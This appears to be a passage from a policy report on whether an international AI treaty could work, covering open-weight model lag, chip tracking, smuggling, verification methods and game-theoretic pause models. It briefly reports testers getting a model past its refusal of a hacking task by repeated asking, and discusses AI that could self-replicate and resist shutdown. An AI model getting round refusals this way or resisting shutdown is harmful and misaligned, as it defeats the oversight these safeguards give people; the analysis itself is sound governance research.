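The dates in the previous section apply to people who train a system from scratch. Most people who want a powerful model won't have to, because they can run a finished one once its weights are public.

Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so it can already hold one of these models, years before it could train one.

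A few chips can run only a few copies of a model, and how much that matters depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs one copy. Somebody who wants to automate AI research probably needs thousands, and therefore a data centre that inspectors could find. Hacking is closer to the pathogen case. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network costs about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

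A developer can't recall released weights, so the remaining protection is mostly the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. When V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply by asking again a few times, without needing to remove that training.

### How far behind the open models are

In the most careful general measurement, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models using a single index of capability that combines the results of many tests. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

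The "not clearly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch AI resampled the test scores many times and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months.

Hacking ability matters more for security than average ability across general tasks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short AISI tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

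In October 2026, the leading open model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their results do not show that the gap shrank until July and then grew.

People can also run fairly strong models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on a set of very hard science questions, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

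In the hypothetical case of the January 2027 model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, these lags bring one deadline forward. With a gap of four to seven months, an equivalent would become available to download between May and August 2027. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, nobody could train that model on sixteen chips until 2032.

### Why the real lag is probably longer

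Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on tests whose questions are public. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. Small models are especially likely to be tuned this way, so the gaming-chip result may overstate their abilities.

The comparison also leaves out some of the strongest closed models. Epoch AI can only score models that have enough public test results, and the leading companies sometimes don't release their best systems. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after the release is ten months behind the company.

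Past lags may be a poor guide to how long open models will take to catch up next time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether later open models will match the jumps themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

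Some evidence points in the other direction. AISI thinks its tests slightly understated what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A model can also be months behind and still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

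If downloadable models actually trail closed ones in hacking by 14 months, twice the measured lag, then the closed models that had solved AISI's hardest hacking test by December 2026 would have downloadable equivalents by early 2028 instead of mid-2027. A treaty negotiated from 2027 at the pace of the fastest comparable arms agreement would not be working until mid-2029. So even with the longer lag, the treaty is very unlikely to stop people from getting today's abilities.

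### Where the chips are

Chips spread more slowly than files because somebody has to make, ship, house and power them, but the supply is growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025.

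Capacity for running AI agents grew even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year. Epoch AI measures this separately because running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed. A treaty that counted only calculations per second could therefore miss much of the growth in how many agents people can run.

Most of this hardware belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The largest sites are also getting bigger. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

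Very large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, largely from satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. Analysts could tell which buildings were in use from the coloured streaks that spinning cooling fans leave in the images, and in one case from the cars parked outside.

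Even so, nobody outside the companies knows where all the AI chips are. The large data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Inspectors with access to sales records would find more of it than analysts with satellite images, but they would still have to match those records to buildings.

China is a distant second to the United States in AI compute. Since 2022, about 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The Horinger site has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

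Chinese developers are already short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years.

### Smuggled chips and smaller owners

Some of China's chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many by two methods that should give roughly the same answer. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which report that chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s went missing or left the legal supply chain. It then adjusts this figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each one sells.

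Together, the two methods suggest that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Trade statistics also look suspicious, because China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

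Legal sales are spreading chips too. Governments outside the United States have backed projects to build up their own AI industries, and these made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also counts at least dozens of smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Barnett notes that most chips are still in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

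### A small share can be a large number

Concentration helps inspectors find most of the world's chips. But a cheat needs only a certain number of chips, and the small share that inspectors miss may include that many.

The smuggled chips were only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but 660,000 H100s in one place would be enough to train the 10^27 FLOP system from the previous section in about six weeks. The chips are scattered, and dealers often sell a few hundred at a time. However, two alleged schemes account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases.

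As the stock grows, inspectors have to find an ever larger share just to keep the number of missing chips constant. If 660,000 H100s were 3 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. The table assumes that it grows 2.5 times a year:

| End of year | World stock, in H100s | Missing chips if inspectors lose 3% | Share they could lose and still be missing only 660,000 |
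|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 million | 660,000 | 3% |
| 2026 | 55 million | 1.7 million | 1.2% |
| 2027 | 138 million | 4.1 million | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 344 million | 10.3 million | 0.2% |

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheat needs for a dangerous training run. If that number falls by two-thirds a year and inspectors keep missing 3 per cent of the chips, the missed chips will be enough for 7.5 times as many dangerous runs each year as the year before.

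The same arithmetic applies to chips outside the largest companies. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so the 29 per cent that the five biggest owners did not hold at the end of that year was almost as large as the entire stock a year earlier. Anyone hoping to monitor the chips outside those companies therefore had more of them to track, even though the five owners' share had risen since early 2024.

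### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they later decided to. The paper describes 15 developments that could make this much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could undo each one:

| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new types of AI, or longer reasoning, that make small training runs dangerous; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of an AI that can survive and spread without people |
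| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; the failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Cheating that defeats the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; governments refusing inspections; a lack of will to enforce the rules |

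The top row consists of knowledge and software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a determined government could in principle find and buy or seize them. Barnett adds that doing so might become effectively impossible if the chips spread widely enough. Politics changes most easily, since a new leader can accept inspections that the last one refused.

However, a reversible failure can cause an irreversible one. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 developments, including a refusal to allow inspections, could lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. If the United States and China refused inspections until 2030 and then changed their minds, the new inspectors could do nothing about a model that somebody had trained in 2029.

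Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem. Training normally puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. A developer could easily keep one secretly, and a developer that deleted them all would have no way to prove it, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Governments would then have to monitor how people use chips, down to the small clusters that could run the model.

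An AI that could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down would be harder still to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Even those measures might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding.

### Why nobody may notice the point of no return

Barnett thinks governments could lose the option of restraint without realising it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, and researchers have no reliable way to measure whether an AI system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. A government waiting for a clear signal might get one only after restraint was no longer possible.

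A government can't use an argument from uncertainty like this to decide when to act, because someone could have made it in 2020 and could make it again in 2035 if nothing terrible had happened. The argument supports modest precautions better than drastic ones. Barnett accordingly recommends measures like tracking chips, building monitoring devices and making companies report what their systems can do. These would leave companies free to continue while giving governments a way to stop them later.

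Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes systems that can substantially help to create a directly dangerous successor, or that somebody could modify to do so. Barnett would let people keep using existing systems on the grounds that they don't meet this definition. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now speeding up the company's research. If that counts as substantial help, governments may already have lost the easier option of restricting only training.

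Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject much of this framework, since they expect society to be able to absorb dangerous capabilities as they spread. If they are right, a government might still be able to manage the danger after a powerful model is released, and Barnett's table would show only when one method of control stops working.

### What could slow the spread

Developers could keep their most dangerous models closed. This works only if all of them do it, because once one developer publishes, everyone can get a dangerous model. Suppose four companies build equally dangerous models in March, May, August and December. Compared with an open release in March, the delay is nine months if only the last company publishes its weights, but two months if the second company does.

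Companies that are behind have good reasons to release their models openly. Free models attract users who would otherwise pay the leaders, and China's president, Xi Jinping, has made open-source AI part of the country's appeal to other nations. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* defends the release of one such model by arguing that it was not at the frontier and probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. That argument weakens as models improve, and a Chinese developer that caught up with its American competitors might well become more cautious about giving its models away.

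Open models also help some defenders. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in the summer of 2026, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ban on open releases would take such tools away from defenders who can't get access to an equally good closed model.

Governments have so far done little to prevent open releases. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports that still need a licence would go through a simpler procedure. Licensing would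 give officials in Beijing a chance to stop a dangerous release, but the draft applies its lightest controls to open-source exports, which can't be recalled.

Chip controls can't stop people from downloading a finished model, but they can delay the development of better ones. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and a developer with 16,000 new chips instead of 200,000 will probably take longer to match the frontier. The delay depends on Washington keeping the controls in place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

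Barnett would also slow the spread of chips to small owners by limiting direct sales and offering them access over the internet instead. New chips would have to report their location to work, and governments would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. A hospital in Kenya could still use the best chips, but they would sit in a large data centre that inspectors could visit. Kenya's government might object that a foreign company or president could then cut the hospital off. That risk is one reason so many countries are buying their own chips.

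## Whether a two-country agreement could hold

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would need to detect violations by the other early enough to respond. Both would also have to stop other countries from overtaking them in the meantime.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to establish where the AI chips are, what their owners use them for, and what research people are doing. New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

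But millions of chips have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had found the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest data centres and couldn't demand anyone's records. Satellites are good at spotting very large sites, but a small one can look like any other building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail, as better algorithms let smaller groups of chips do dangerous work. In the eight proposals for AI agreements they compared,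 most of the detail was about monitoring known sites.

If inspectors can reliably track new chips, they need to do a large search for existing ones only once, when the agreement begins. An earlier start would leave them fewer chips to find.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to rule out a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for this called compute accounting. The owner logs what every chip did, and inspectors test whether the log is true. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip time is not enough for a banned run.

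100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors must account for 99.7 per cent of that. They can check the owner's log by repeating a random sample of the work. If the owner has falsified 0.3 per cent of the entries, and repeating a false entry always exposes it, a sample of 1,000 entries gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

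Another method limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to users, but it wouldn't let the group take part efficiently in a much larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also favour adding a secure processor beside each AI chip to record or restrict its work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

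*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts the available methods by how ready they are:

| Purpose | Ready now | Near-term | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Power use, trade data, cloud companies' records | Chip registry, location tracking by software, customer checks | Meters on each chip that count operations |
| Verification | Physical inspection | Reports from chips with ordinary commercial security | Proof of how a developer trained a model; reports secure enough for a treaty |
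| Enforcement | Export controls, cutting off cloud customers | Limits on network connections, controls on suppliers | Off-switches built into the hardware |

A treaty most needs the methods in the last column. Some of the others may arrive sooner because the United States wants them to enforce its export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods that could show, within about a year, where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. They think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

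*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of development but note that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that needed a deal next month could let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

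Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. At Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has a commercial reason to be optimistic because it makes this kind of equipment. A method that works on one rack also may not work on 100,000 chips.

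No single method of detecting violations has to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks. Some are on the chips, some are elsewhere in the data centre, and some rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 95 per cent chance. In practice the layers would not be independent, because a government that can tamper with its hardware can also intimidate its staff.

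### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, unpublished training methods, customers' data and military work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal inspection would prove compliance without exposing either side's most important secrets. Its researchers note that a scheme might be adequate for protecting traffic statistics but useless for protecting state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

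This is a serious problem for compute accounting, because inspectors can't repeat a computation without its code and data. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, would have the computation repeated in a data centre that both countries had examined and trusted not to leak. Inspectors would learn only whether it matched the log. Building such a data centre would be difficult, because each country would have to trust the chips inside it.

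*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial way around this by recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would make it harder for a country to change its account of that data later, but inspectors would still need a way to check what the data meant.

The two countries could reduce suspicion by developing the equipment together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examines how such joint research might work. They conclude that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take further research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Secrecy will probably remain hardest to overcome in military AI. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for AI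 inside weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles, so an early agreement would do better to leave such rules out.

### Checking the research

Research leaves less physical evidence than chips do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors have no known way to reliably find every group of chips that small. They would have a better chance of detecting research on ideas that can be shown to work only in large experiments.

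Scher lists 28 ways to check or reinforce a research ban. Besides the interviews and whistleblower protection in the MIRI draft, governments could search suspicious premises and pay informers. An American programme for reporting financial misconduct pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Companies doing permitted research could have an AI system read all their code and report only possible violations to inspectors, although inspectors would need to know that it read everything and couldn't be fooled.

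A ban could slow research even if inspectors missed some of it, because most people avoid work that could send them to prison and investors avoid funding it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, that would slow progress to between 8 and 28 per cent of its former rate if compute for experiments stayed the same. If efficiency had been tripling every year before the ban, it would take at least 27 years, instead of 7.7, before sixteen chips could train today's 10^27 FLOP system.

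Those figures are based on humans doing the research, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing much or perhaps all of it by the time any agreement takes effect. That would make secret research harder to find. But inspectors could watch everything an AI system does without violating anyone's privacy, so governments might accept much stricter monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

### How much time there would be to respond

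Inspectors only have to catch a cheating country before it gains something that the other country can't take back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long inspectors would have and how that time changes during a pause.

In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower progresses by doing its own research and copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs more than six months to catch up.

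Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower starts by closing 16.7 points a month, of which 3.4 come from its own research and 13.3 from copying. When the gap has fallen to 50 points, copying supplies only half as much, and the follower closes about 10 points a month. It catches up after 12 months. In general, at constant research speed, the time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, here 0.133, and u is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research, here 3.9.

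In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up, copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share. Gan inferred it by calculating how much copying would fit both the lead and the 12-month catch-up time given in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. With a constant research speed, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

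Now suppose both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The visible gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and catches up sooner:

| When the follower starts cheating | Months to catch up with the halted leader |
|---|---|
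| Start of the pause | 12.0 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 |

If the leader can restart at once, these are also how long it has to discover the cheating and act. A rule that inspectors must find any secret project within ten months would work at the start of the pause but would be too slow a year later.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

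Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each outcome gets a score, which is the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better to advance whatever the other does, so they race and each scores 1.0. With monitoring, if one country cheats and the other discovers it in time, the other restarts and the cheating country scores 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is p, a secret advance scores 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once p exceeds about 32 per cent.

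Inspectors have to look much harder to achieve a 32 per cent chance of detection over six months than over 12. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 points at the start of the pause, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. Pausing is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will accept a larger reduction than that. The reduction reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.89 months, and after that both countries would rather race.

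The date moves a great deal if the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
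| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |

Matching safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose if the agreement collapses. Each is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspectors.

The cheaper agreement does not fail at 31.8 months in Gan's example. The pause lasts three years, so by then both countries would restart before one that cheated could catch up. With a five-year pause, the agreement would fail at about month 37 under the same equations.

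### How far to trust these dates

The scores are invented, and Gan presents the dates as illustrations rather than forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The dates also depend on a weak standard of deterrence. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If both governments insisted on a 90 per cent chance of discovering a violation in time, the burden of monitoring would start at 5.2 points, over three times what either would accept.

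The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main example, a country scores more by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). But Gan also calibrates the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, which are much more pessimistic. With those risks, a race from the start of the pause would bring an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race against it. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement is then worth keeping only until month 10.4.

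However, being overtaken may matter less than the model assumes. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full three years, the follower would pass the leader's halted AI. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses scientists in every field, because the follower's research is much slower once it has nothing to copy. So the response window matters most if even a temporary lead is useful, for example because the follower could attack during it.

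Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, is easier to compare with evidence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, but the combined power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Gan's rate therefore fits a leading company better than a whole country. If compute doubles every nine months instead, refitting Gan's model to the same lead and catch-up time moves the date from month 18.9 to about month 27.

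China's compute may grow even more slowly if export controls continue to hold back its chipmakers. That would give the United States longer to respond to Chinese cheating, but China is likely to demand an end to the controls as part of a deal.

### A five-year pause

Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts would last five years. In Gan's main example, the freeze lasts less than a third of that, or about three years with cheaper monitoring. The comparison is rough because Gan's freeze starts at an earlier stage, when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research. Still, Plan A would need monitoring to get cheaper as the response window shrank, or a way to stop the window from shrinking.

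The simplest way to keep the response window the same would be for both countries to stop adding chips. Gan treats the growth of compute as something the agreement doesn't affect, but a treaty could limit chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. Chipmakers would lose a great deal of business, and countries hoping to use more of today's AI would have to wait.

Plan A's aim of letting China and others catch up could also make the agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model, countries that are more alike have less time to respond to each other. If they were equal in capability and compute, and six months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, no agreement would be worth starting at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If a decisive lead took 12 months of progress, the agreement would last until month 12.4. China may not sign without equality, but equality would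 require faster or cheaper monitoring.

### What happens to the chips after a pause

Chips that accumulate during a pause also make ending it more dangerous. If a country's compute doubles every six months, it has 64 times as much after three years, and research in Gan's model goes eight times as fast. The leader then needs only 3.6 months for progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause, or about six months if compute doubles every nine months. Either way, governments would have much less time to notice and correct problems.

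Companies don't have to use the extra chips to progress faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a company starting a year late could follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research or for serving customers. But a company in a race would be tempted to use all its compute to move faster, so the agreement would need to limit the pace of development after the pause as well as set the pause's length.

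A longer pause could still be much safer than no pause, but in Gan's model this depends on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If it does, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone, two years of joint restraint and safety research reduce the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. If the follower carries on to the same stage with weaker safety research, the chance after a two-year pause is 79 per cent. So an agreement that expires before both countries know how to build the next systems safely may achieve very little.

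### Countries outside the deal

Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, another country could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain a couple of years.

These rough estimates from 2025 are for the time an outsider would need to reach the halted frontier. It would need longer to build superintelligence, though Scher and colleagues don't know how much longer. Catching up might also take longer than the outsider's present lag suggests, for the reason Gan gives. If copying supplies 80 per cent of its progress and the leaders stop making discoveries, an outsider two years behind would need four years to catch up, assuming its compute doesn't grow.

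Whether a couple of years is enough depends on how the two countries use them. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, so a similar process with the rest of the world would take too long even on the four-year estimate. But to slow the spread of new chips, the two countries would need consent only from the few places that chip production depends on, above all Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

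That is a small multilateral agreement, and each of these places would want something for joining. Chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would have to admit inspectors and perhaps turn away customers. Taiwan is also an awkward partner because Beijing claims it as part of China, so its factories might need a separate arrangement. The United States has some experience organising suppliers. In November 2026 it and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times. But that group formed to address risks involving China, and a joint agreement would need some of the same countries to enforce rules on China's behalf too.

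A larger number of countries already own chips. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join once they understand the danger, especially if the United States and China offer security guarantees and access to data centres for permitted work. Sanctions could pressure those that refused. These measures might well persuade a country with a few thousand chips and no ambition to build superintelligence. A rich country with its own AI industry would have more reason to hold out, or to sign and then obstruct inspections.

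The number of countries that matter would also grow. Training today's 10^27 FLOP system in three months would take 300,000 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training an equally capable system in the same time would take about 33,000 after two years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, it would take 3,000, which many cloud companies could supply. A research ban would slow these efficiency gains, but only if it also worked in countries outside the agreement.

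A two-country deal could therefore start quickly and cover most of the danger, then spread to the chipmakers while they still have few factories. The two countries can briefly put off the slower work of getting all other countries to admit inspectors. The Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections took 12 years to cover 85 countries. To move faster, the United States and China would have to start recruiting other countries before they finished negotiating with each other.

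## What the talks have produced so far

Multilateral and US-China diplomacy on advanced AI both began in November 2023. Early that month, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments should hold talks on AI. After three years, neither track has produced a binding limit on training or running a frontier model.

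| Talks | Years spent | What they have produced | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | A draft text and a decision to keep talking until 2028 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | 2, to an agreed text | A treaty on AI, human rights and democracy | Yes, but no limits on training or capabilities |
| AI summits | 3 | Four declarations, voluntary promises by companies and a scientific report | None |
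| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 3 | An expert panel and a forum for governments | None |
| United States and China | 3 | A statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | None |

### Four summits and a convention

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed it. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but did not agree to restrict anything.

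At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to define a level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They included Zhipu, now called Z.ai, the Chinese company that later released GLM-5.2. No other summit has come as close to limiting development. But each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has crossed it.

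Summit hosts have given more time to investment and access and less to catastrophic risk, and the summits' names have changed accordingly. Bletchley was an AI Safety Summit, Paris hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, signed the one in New Delhi, but its commitments were voluntary. So far, the United States and China have signed the same summit declaration only when it required little of them.

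The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, began formal negotiations on a legally binding AI convention in 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that September. Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider banning uses that don't.

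Two years is fast for a treaty, but the convention avoids the hardest subjects. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt their national security work, and doesn't limit compute. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention shows that a few dozen governments can quickly agree on AI rules when they don't threaten anyone's position in the AI race.

### The United Nations

The UN has mostly created forums for discussion. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics to an advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. That report helped create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Global Dialogue held its first session on July 6 and 7, 2026, almost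 three years after the advisory body first met in late 2023.

The panel can help with research consensus, but its mandate covers only civilian AI and bars it from prescribing policy. It released a preliminary report at the July meeting. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report called for guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced a child safety pledge, a fund, a network to help countries build their AI skills, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These may all be worthwhile, but none would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

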